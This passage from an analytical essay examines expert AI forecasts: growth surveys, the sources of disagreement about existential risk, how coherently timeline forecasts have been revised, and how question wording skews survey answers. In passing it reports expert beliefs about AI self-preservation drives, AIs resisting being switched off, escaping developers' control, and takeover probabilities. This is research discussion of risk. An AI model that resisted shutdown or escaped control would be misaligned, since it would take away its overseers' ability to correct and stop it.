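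It doesn't fit the groups in the survey, though. Economists put the combined probability of moderate and rapid progress at 61% and AI experts put it at 62%, but under rapid progress, economists forecast 3.5% growth in the late 2040s and AI experts forecast 5.3%. Cunningham also reports that forecasters on Metaculus expect rapid gains in AI capabilities and fairly flat economic trends, the same combination the economists gave. The survey may have missed the people Cunningham had in mind, since only 27 participants worked in the AI industry and some company leaders expect much faster growth than any group's median forecast.

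### Do institutions set the pace?

Economists who expected capable AI but ordinary growth gave their reasons in written answers. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, lists the main ones. Electricity, cars and personal computers raised productivity only decades after they spread. Power plants and data centres take years to build, businesses need time to adopt new tools, and some industries will still depend on human labour. An ageing population and trade wars could also offset some of the gains.

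Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a broader version of this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that how fast the effects arrive will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capabilities. Someone who holds this view can coherently move her capability forecasts forward by years without changing most of her other forecasts.

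Slow adoption can weaken the link between when AI becomes capable and when its effects arrive, depending on what causes the delay. If hospitals need 15 years to reorganise around AI once it is good enough, AI that arrives five years sooner will change hospitals five years sooner. The link weakens only if hospitals change on a schedule set by other things, such as retirements, budgets and legislation, so that AI arriving earlier goes unused for longer.

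The opposing view is that sufficiently capable AI would remove many of the bottlenecks itself. If AI could automate both production and research, a larger economy could build more machines, which would generate more ideas and further growth. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2024 and, according to Karger and colleagues, gave roughly even odds to explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. Many economists doubt that even AI capable of most mental work would cause such growth, and Besiroglu debated the question with the economist Matt Clancy in *The Great Inflection?*. In the survey, the fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh the obstacles.

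This reply is strong when the bottleneck is a shortage of skilled work. The rapid scenario includes robots that can work in any factory, and a forecaster who takes that literally should expect power plants to go up faster than they do now. The reply is weaker when the bottleneck is permission. An AI could design a drug in an afternoon, but patients would still have to take it for months before anyone knew whether it was safe, and a legislature could refuse to let the AI prescribe it. Competition might wear down some of those refusals, because refusing means giving up more as AI becomes more capable.

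The economists' answers can't show which of these views is right, because they are forecasts, not observations. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have stuck too closely to the historical growth figures, which the survey displayed prominently beside each question. The institutional argument seems most convincing for the next several years. It is less convincing as a reason to expect 3.5% growth in the late 2040s, about two decades after AI has overtaken people at most tasks.

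### What divides experts on existential risk

Nobody has published a similar decomposition for catastrophic risk, but one survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), asked experts about the beliefs behind their views. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

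Field found two clusters of beliefs. People in the first, "AI as controllable tool", tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can switch them off if they misbehave, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People in the second, "AI as uncontrollable agent", expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned, including many who thought the risks are overstated.

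Most of the beliefs that define the outlooks are about what powerful AI would be like, which suggests that experts disagree about consequences, but the groups also differ about capabilities.

| Average agreement, 1 to 5 | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
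| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The first two rows are about how close AGI is, and on both, the safety researchers' average differed from the academics' by well over a point. The biggest gap in the table is over whether people could switch off a dangerous system. The groups nearly agreed that advanced AIs would develop a drive for self-preservation, so many academics seem to expect the drive but doubt that it would stop people from switching the system off. However, the safety researchers' averages are all exact multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from just seven people, and differences of less than a point could easily be due to chance.

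Field also asked how well participants knew various technical ideas. The least concerned were the least familiar with concepts from AI safety, such as instrumental convergence, the prediction that AIs with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, including staying switched on. According to the survey's results, 63% of experts had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which can't be right if 37% knew at least a little about it.)

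Field concludes that safety advocates should start by explaining the basic concepts. The survey doesn't show that this would make sceptics more worried, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about AI safety, and people who study it for a living are both familiar with the concepts and worried. Most of the safety researchers surveyed came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. If unfamiliarity explains some of the scepticism, a better benchmark score wouldn't remove it, because someone who has never considered why an AI might resist being switched off has no particular reason to find a more capable one more dangerous.

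### From growth to catastrophe

The economic study is an imperfect guide to disagreements about catastrophe, partly because its questions could miss extinction risk. Participants gave the rates that they thought growth had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of falling below, and were told to enter −100% if human economic activity ceased. Someone who gave extinction a 5% chance would not have had to enter −100%, because the lowest threshold was 10%. Two people could therefore submit very similar growth forecasts even if one was far more worried about extinction.

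The reasons to expect slow effects also apply less to some catastrophes. Faster growth requires millions of businesses to change how they work. An AI that escaped its developers' control, or helped someone make a biological weapon, could do enormous harm before most businesses had adopted it. Slow adoption gives more protection against dangers that build up gradually, such as governments and companies handing over so many decisions to AI that people can no longer take them back.

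Expectations about AI progress should therefore matter more for risk than for growth, and the expert panel's medians suggest that they do. Assuming rapid rather than slow progress raises the economists' growth forecast for 2025–2029 by about two-thirds, from 2.0% to 3.3%, but raises the panel's estimate of catastrophic risk by 2100 fivefold, from 2% to 10%.

Even so, disagreement about the pace of progress can't account for most of the disagreement about risk. If two people held the panel's median conditional estimates, but one was certain of slow progress and the other of rapid progress, their overall risk estimates would differ by eight percentage points. The concerned and sceptical forecasters who argued for two months in 2023 finished about 20 points apart, although both groups thought powerful AI was very likely by 2100. The comparison is rough because the two studies define catastrophe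 differently and the panel's scenarios cover progress only up to 2030.

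## Do published timeline forecasts move as a coherent forecaster's would?

Surveys usually reach an expert once or twice, but a few forecasters publish a new timeline every few months and explain why it changed. We can therefore compare their records with a rule about how a coherent person's probabilities move over time.

As with Yael's answers about the METR crux, a coherent forecaster's probability now equals the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Statisticians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*.

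A coherent forecaster may know the likely direction of her next update, as long as a small chance of a big move the other way balances it. Joe Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. She is 99% sure that her probability will rise by one point, but there is a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points, so her expected change is zero.

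### Carlsmith on predictable worry

Carlsmith, who has written about AI risk for the funder Open Philanthropy, published his argument in 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out. Many people who had dismissed the risk were suddenly much more worried, which made sense if they hadn't expected AI to improve so quickly. But Carlsmith had expected it, at least in the abstract, and he noticed that he still felt surprised at a gut level.

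Suppose someone is 80% sure that a future model will be "scary smart". She would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so her estimate today should be 42%. But with nothing frightening in view yet, she may just say 10%. Or she may do the calculation but put the risk in the scary case at only 20%, which gives 18%. When the model arrives, she jumps to 50%. Most of that jump was avoidable, because she already expected the model.

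He found the same mistake in his own work. He had once put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, while giving a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. Together these imply that he would put the risk at about 8% once such AI existed. He realised he expected to be much more frightened than that, and concluded that 5% had been too low.

It isn't always right to defer to the fear you expect to feel later. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that she will overestimate the chance of a crash once she is on board, so she shouldn't raise her estimate in advance. Carlsmith grants this and says that when to defer is a matter of judgment. He trusts his later self on AI mainly because he will have seen far more evidence by then. That seems reasonable, but it is weaker support for trusting a reaction in the first week after a product launch.

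Some people can also coherently expect to grow more worried. In an example Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, you are in a boat and 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. A waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is now 8%. You will probably travel the first mile, see no sign, and raise your estimate to 10%. An expert who thinks powerful AI is likely this century, and probably survivable, is in a similar position. But with the example's numbers, her estimate should rise only from 8% to 10%. If it reaches 50%, she has either learned something else or misjudged the danger earlier.

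### Measuring how much someone changes her mind

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test of coherence that needs only the probabilities a forecaster reports, not the average of what she expects to believe, which nobody can observe. They define *movement* as the sum of the squared changes in her reported probability p, and *uncertainty* as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a coherent forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

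The proof takes one line of algebra. If she goes from p to q, movement minus uncertainty reduction is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

She knows p before the news arrives, so the first factor is fixed, and the second averages zero by the martingale property. For example, suppose she is at 40% and is equally likely to move to 60% or 20%. Her movement will be 0.04 either way. Her uncertainty is 0.24 now and will be either 0.24 or 0.16, so it falls by 0.04 on average.

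Here is an invented forecaster's probability that AI will be able to do all AI research by the end of 2030.

| | Probability | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 40% | – | 0.24 |
| April | 60% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| July | 35% | 0.0625 | 0.2275 |
| October | 55% | 0.04 | 0.2475 |
| January | 30% | 0.0625 | 0.21 |

Her movement adds up to 0.205, but her uncertainty has fallen by only 0.03, so she has changed her mind a lot and is nearly as unsure as when she began. Someone who overreacts to each piece of news could produce this pattern, but so could a coherent forecaster who received conflicting news that year. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a coherent forecaster who starts at 50% and keeps forecasting until the question resolves has less than a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.07. Their numerical work suggests that the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. At about 0.05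 per revision, she would need 26 revisions, or more than six years of quarterly updates, to reach even 1.31.

The test works much better on many series pooled. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than the forecasters' gains in certainty justified. Careless reporting could produce some excess, but to produce that much, the reported numbers would have had to differ implausibly from people's real beliefs. So we should expect even good forecasters of AI timelines to show some excess movement.

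### Why a median date can keep slipping

AI forecasters usually publish a median date instead of a probability, and median dates don't have the martingale property. Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster thinks powerful AI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't arrived already. Her median is 2033.

| | Now | If AI arrives in 2027 (10%) | If it doesn't (90%) | Average |
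|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median date | 2033 | 2027 | 2034 | 2033.3 |
| Chance of arrival by the end of 2033 | 52.2% | 100% | 46.9% | 52.2% |

Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that by next January her median date for AI will have moved a year later, and that it will move another year later by the following January if AI still hasn't arrived. She is coherent, although critics could accuse her of forever postponing the date. Her probability that AI arrives by a fixed deadline will likely fall, but the small chance that it jumps to 100% balances the likely decline, so the expected change is zero.

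The *average* arrival date does have the martingale property, but that does little to help us test whether a forecaster is coherent. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of averages could come from a coherent person if we don't know how spread out her beliefs are. A two-year shift that would be dramatic for someone sure of the date to within three years is trivial for someone whose timeline runs past 2070.

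### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The best public record comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Their forecasts cover several milestones, so reading them as one series is misleading.

- **Automated Coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
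- **TED-AI**, or top-expert-dominating AI: AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is what the group means by AGI.

The table gives medians unless it says otherwise.

| | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | TED-AI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | TED-AI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
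| April 2026 | TED-AI | About 1.5 years sooner | About 1.5 years sooner |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028, all authors | 35–65% before 2028, all authors |

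The 2025 dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which the group wrote because newspapers had exaggerated the delay. The group's scenario *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is set in 2027 because they considered that the single most likely year. Their medians were later, and Kokotajlo's had already moved from 2027 to 2028 by publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Reporters then compared the old most likely year with the new median.

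The real shift was still large. In the nine months from April 2025 to January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half. The passage of time alone would explain less than a year of that for a forecaster like the one above. Some of the rest came from the two correcting their own model, which isn't quite the same as learning about the world. Forecasters who find an arithmetic mistake should change their answer, but the martingale property assumes they make no such mistakes.

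The direction of the updates reversed in 2026. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) subtitled their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" They had concluded that the length of coding task AI can complete was doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of how long a task an Automated Coder must be able to handle, from three years of human work to one.

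In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described their timelines as only slightly shorter. They also changed the question. Their forecasts now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention, for example. They admitted they had been unclear about this before and that some of them had already been assuming it. Ruling out slowdowns can only make the expected date earlier, so part of the August change may come from the new wording.

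Lifland's longer record looks most like slow updating. The AGI median was 2060 in 2021, then 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and, in April 2025, 2031. A coherent median tends to drift later while AGI has not arrived, so five moves in a row towards earlier dates require either repeated surprises or a habit of reacting too little to each one. There were real surprises, as Lifland wrote in 2022 of having "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, all five would be towards earlier dates about 3% of the time. That figure is less striking because we noticed the pattern only after looking at the dates, and Lifland's next moves were towards later dates.

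### The mood of 2025

Many other people also shortened and then lengthened their timelines that year. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) writes that OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, persuaded much of the AI world that AGI was close, but that by the end of the year people expected it later than they had before those models appeared.

People had hoped that training AI on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, would also make it better at messier work, but it mostly didn't. Analysts also calculated that over two-thirds of the improvement came from letting models think for longer, which companies could not afford to keep multiplying. Wiblin considers this the best available explanation but isn't confident in it, since AI companies have usually found something new to scale up when the old method stalled.

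On Metaculus, the forecast date for AGI moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 about a year later. A forecaster who assumes AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't already arrived, would move the date 12 months later after a year without AGI, which accounts for 12 of those 28 months. The date can also move without anyone changing their mind, because people join and leave Metaculus.

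A reversal like this can be coherent. If reasoning models might have led to AGI quickly, their arrival should have made people expect it sooner, and evidence that the method didn't generalise should have undone that change. But the speed of the reversal also fits a known bias. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. A forecaster with that bias would overreact to each product launch and then respond too slowly to more important evidence.

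Kokotajlo did not follow the crowd. In February 2025, with excitement about reasoning models still high, he moved his median a year later.

### A surprise the model had nearly ruled out

In early November 2026, METR published a report on Anthropic's progress. Its main result, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, was that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed was due to AI itself.

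Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use that figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions, there was less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November.

The group responded by conditionalizing on the reported acceleration. The model produces a timeline by simulating many futures, each with different assumptions. The group discarded the runs that didn't match the acceleration, just as one would cross out the futures in which C is false, and few runs were left. In those, the median arrival date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027.

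The forecast moved later than that date when runs were also required to match an estimated acceleration of 1.2 in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The overall judgment was that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive some time in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development.

A partial update was right, because filtering treats METR's uncertain figure as certain. METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the benchmark problems are. It also removed the evidence for one of its main claims, that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, from the public version. Jeffrey's rule suits such a case better. If the matching runs gave an 85% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 and the others gave 30%, a person who was 60% sure of the acceleration should put the chance at 63%.

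Filtering also assumes that the model is sound, and the surprise is evidence that it isn't. Suppose the forecasters had been 90% confident in the model, and thought an acceleration this large had a 4% chance if the model was sound and a 20% chance if it was badly wrong. Seeing the acceleration should cut their confidence to 64%, which is 0.9 × 4% divided by (0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20%). They would then be relying on a model they trusted less, and on the unusual runs that happened to match one number. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and reached no strong conclusions. A single 4% event doesn't show that a model is wrong, especially one that makes many predictions, but the February 2027 date deserves less weight than its precision suggests.

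Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues that many people reacting to the news were making updates they should have made months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their internal pace, and asks what they had expected METR to find. Carlsmith makes the same complaint, and it has some force against people who had no forecast. But the AI Futures Project had written down a probability, and the news was surprising relative to its own forecast, though Mowshowitz could reply that the probability was too low given what the companies had said. He puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

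We can make one rough check of Lifland's forecasts using a fixed deadline. In the 2022 poll on risk by arrival date, Lifland gave AGI a 9% chance of arriving before 2030. In November 2026, the group gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. If Lifland was at the bottom of that range, the estimate has roughly quadrupled. A coherent forecaster's probability has at most a 1/x chance of ever growing x-fold, so in 2022 Lifland should have given at most about a one-in-four chance to a rise this large, which makes it unlikely but far from impossible.

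### Did their risk estimates move as well?

The November update gives no probability of catastrophe. Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would put humanity in an extremely bad position. Kokotajlo wrote on X that he felt fear, sadness and anger. We can't tell from either statement whether their estimates of the risk rose or were already high.

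Lifland put the risk at 55% for arrival in the 2030s and 60% for arrival in the late 2020s. If only the timeline has changed since the 2022 poll, and nearly all of the probability of arrival now falls before 2040, Lifland's overall estimate should have risen from about 50% to between those two figures. That is a rise of less than ten points for a very large change in timeline. An unchanged 50% would mean that Lifland had become slightly more optimistic about early AI, and 80% would mean that Lifland had become much more pessimistic about it.

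Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, has given more numbers. They answer several different questions.

| Christiano, November 2026 | Estimate | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AI able to overthrow the government within a year | 1 in 3 | No slowing down |
| AI takeover within a year | About 10% | None reported |
| AI takeover within three years | Near 50% | Labs take no proactive steps |
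| Things end disastrously | 50% | Development goes as fast as possible |

The first, from *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), is a forecast of capability, not of harm. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports the second, and *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the third. The last is a paraphrase in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and has no deadline. Someone who saw only "50%" in two articles could easily think both reported the same estimate.

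Christiano's first two estimates are consistent. A takeover within a year presumably requires AI capable of it, so the risk of takeover can't exceed the one-in-three chance of such AI, and his 10% estimate is below that limit. If both estimates rest on the same assumptions, they imply about a 30% chance of takeover given that such AI arrives within the year.

In a 2023 post, *My views on "doom"*, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with no deadline. His new figure of 50% is for a takeover within three years if labs don't act. Such a takeover would also count toward the old estimate, so the 22% could still hold only if he thinks the chance that labs fail to act is at most 44% (0.44 × 50% is 22%). He is publicly urging them to stop work on better algorithms, which suggests he doesn't expect them to do so unprompted. His estimate has therefore probably risen, but the size of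 the increase depends on how likely he thinks labs are to act, which he hasn't said.

It is harder still to say whether METR's report changed his view. In September, two months before it came out, he already saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Those words could mean a 3% risk or a 10% one.

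Forecasters may have moved closer together on timelines while remaining far apart. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil now gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. In 2025 he appeared on Patel's podcast in an episode called *AGI is still 30 years away*. His views may not have shifted as much as this suggests, because AGI and full automation are different milestones and an episode title isn't a forecast.

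### Too few series to convict anyone

These records can't support a formal test of coherence. Augenblick and Rabin recommend their pooled test only when total movement is at least 3. If Lifland went from 9% to 35% on AGI before 2030, that four-year change adds only about 0.07. Reaching 3 would take more than 40 changes that large, and most of the published revisions are median dates, which don't count toward the total.

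The series also aren't independent. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead share a model and rely heavily on METR's measurements. In August, Kokotajlo set one of his assumptions partly by deferring to Lifland. If METR's report is wrong, all three made the same mistake in the same week, so it would be wrong to count them as three separate cases of overreaction. We also know about these forecasters because their bold predictions attracted attention, so they may not update as ordinary researchers do.

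Finally, the test is poor at detecting people who never update. Someone who has put the risk of catastrophe at 5% every year since 2016 shows no movement and no reduction in uncertainty, so she passes perfectly whether she reconsidered the evidence each year or never looked at it.

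## Which ways of asking reveal incoherence?

When an expert never changes her estimate, researchers have to ask her more questions to learn whether her view is coherent. For example, they can reword the original question, or ask a related one whose answer limits what her estimate can consistently be.

A *framing effect* is a difference in answers caused by wording or response format when the underlying question is the same. Equivalent propositions must have equal probabilities, so someone whose answer depends on the wording is incoherent. Most surveys give each wording to a different random group. Because the groups are alike apart from the question they see, a large gap between them means that some members would have answered the other version differently.

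### Tasks, occupations and dates

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 about full automation of labour. The combined forecast for full automation was 69 years later than the one for HLMI, and the gap was even wider in 2016 and 2022. HLMI means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Such machines should also be able to do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI.

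The questions differed in other ways. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about full automation first forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Some may also have answered about when employers would adopt the machines, although the question asked only about feasibility. Grace and colleagues don't know which explanation is right. Answers about adoption wouldn't contradict forecasts of feasibility, but they would still mislead readers who take the question literally.

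The response format matters even when the definition stays the same. Researchers asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities by fixed years put it 34 years away. The earlier surveys found a gap in the same direction. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the team weights them equally. Each person answered in only one format, so the survey can't show how many individuals would contradict themselves.

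The format also determines how far a few extreme answers can pull an average, because a probability can't go above 100% but a date can be centuries away. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), members of the public predicted what AI researchers would say about AI that has its own experiences. Their probability answers had a mean of 48% and a median of 50%, but their year answers had a median of 2035 and a mean of 2076. Anyone comparing one survey's median date with another's mean could mistake a gap like this for a forty-year change of mind.

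Changing a few words of the extinction question in Grace's survey to ask about losing control of AI raised the average risk estimate by about three percentage points. A bigger inconsistency appears between the extinction questions and the question about HLMI's long-run effects. On the long-run question, respondents divided 100% among several kinds of outcome and gave "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" an average of 9%. Asked directly about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, they gave averages of 14% to 19%, depending on the wording. If extinction and disempowerment count as extremely bad outcomes, their probability can't exceed that of extremely bad outcomes overall.

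Differences between random groups can't explain this gap. The outcome question had 2,704 answers and the three extinction questions had 2,637 between them, so nearly everyone answered both kinds. Some people must have contradicted themselves, unless they thought that disempowerment might not be extremely bad or that AI weaker than HLMI might cause extinction. People tend to give an event more probability when a question singles it out than when it is one item in a list, which seems the most likely explanation for much of the gap. Anyone could use the public data to count how many people gave extinction or disempowerment a higher probability than an extremely bad outcome.

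### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The largest known framing effect comes from members of the public, not experts. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates as a comparison for its 2022 tournament. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger explains that the institute recruited these participants through Prolific, an online survey platform, and then surveyed the same group again with a different version of the survey.

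The new version listed about ten events with known odds, including getting tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times smaller than 5%. The median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

The list contains no evidence about extinction, so a coherent person who meant 5% would have written "1 in 20". At least one of the two medians must therefore poorly reflect what people believed. Asking for percentages may have raised the first median. The percentages people see in daily life are mostly between 1 and 99, so someone who considers extinction very unlikely may write 2% without meaning 1 in 50. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself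 an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

The examples may have pushed the second median down. When the institute later removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. The follow-up introduced the examples and the "1 in X" format together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. An experiment could separate their effects by giving some people percentages with the examples, and others odds without them.

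Examples can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million, then revised the guess to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000. This is one person's guess about a risk with recorded deaths, so the result may not apply to estimates of human extinction, which has no past cases.

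At the time of the interview, the institute hadn't tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers would be less affected than the public, because those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers. This pattern is only mildly reassuring, since it doesn't show how researchers would respond to a new format. Even an effect a thousand times weaker than the public's would lower a 5% estimate to less than 0.01%.

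Some public estimates are unstable even when the wording doesn't change. According to *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, two surveys by the researcher Spencer Greenberg each asked more than 200 people the same question, and the medians were 1% and 0.00001%. A median can jump like this if answers cluster at two distant values, with about half the sample in each cluster. The answer options also matter. Six of Greenberg's 18 options were below 1%, while the lowest option in another team's survey was 1%, labelled "No chance, almost no chance".

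### Wording against a year of progress

The table compares these gaps with the changes between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers. Its last row is about the public.

| What changed | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| HLMI became full automation of labour | 69 years later |
| Naming years became giving probabilities | 17 years later |
| A year passed (HLMI) | 13 years earlier |
| A year passed (full automation) | 48 years earlier |
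| "AI advances" became "human inability to control" AI | Average extinction risk up 3.2 points |
| A year passed ("AI advances") | Average extinction risk up 0.5 points |
| Percentages became "1 in X" with examples | Median AI extinction risk from 2% to 1 in 30 million |

Changing a question's wording can therefore affect answers more than the passing of a year in which OpenAI released both ChatGPT and GPT-4. The surveys can still track change if a wording shifts answers by the same amount every year, because the shift cancels when researchers subtract one year's answer from the next. But estimates from different questions are very hard to compare.

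In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event on AI answered a version of Grace's general extinction question before the event began. Their average was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers in Grace's survey. The audience had chosen to attend, the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, people picked a range instead of typing a number, and more than two years had passed since the researchers answered. Any of these differences could have raised the average, and the survey can't separate their effects. The ranges also hide updates, since someone who went from 41% to 59% would tick the same box before and after the event.

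### A share reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts on its panel what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best match for the general level of AI progress. In November 2025, it reported the average answers as the chances experts gave each scenario, including 23% for rapid progress by 2030 and 28% for slow progress.

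Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a forecast of a vote share is not a probability. A model that forecasts 55% of the vote for a candidate might give that candidate a 90% chance of winning.

Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 80% of the panel to choose that scenario, and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose it anyway. The average share she expects is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10%, or 24%. But the most likely share is 10%, because she thinks rapid progress probably won't happen. She could reasonably answer 24% or 10%, and neither is her probability of rapid progress. The institute's scoring rule rewards answering 24%, but few people would work that out in the middle of a long survey, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading the question.

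Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, defended the unusual question because it can be scored. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes. *Improving judgments of existential risk* also recommends this approach, a form of reciprocal scoring, and there is some evidence for it. Karger describes an experiment with 1,500 members of the public. A third of them just gave forecasts, a third earned money for accuracy, and a third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unpaid group.

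This supports paying people to predict a well-chosen group, but a predicted share is still not a probability. The institute accepted the criticism and by 2 December had reworded the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

Bouchard had first raised a different complaint, that calling the mildest scenario "slow" might lead respondents to treat it as the least they should expect. That scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and AI that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Murphy replied that "best matching" covers anyone who expects less, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Both points are fair, but neither shows that the labels had no effect. Only a second version with a milder scenario at the bottom could show that. Murphy said the institute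 was testing framing effects within the panel.

The institute could keep its scoring and still learn what panelists believe by asking each person for her own probability of rapid progress and the share of votes she expects if it happens and if it doesn't. The expert above would answer 20%, 80% and 10%, which imply an overall share of 24%. If she predicts an overall share far from that, she has probably misunderstood one of the questions.

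### What each check can find

| Method | What it needs | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-sample wording | Equivalent questions and large random groups | Answers that depend on wording | Which individuals are inconsistent |
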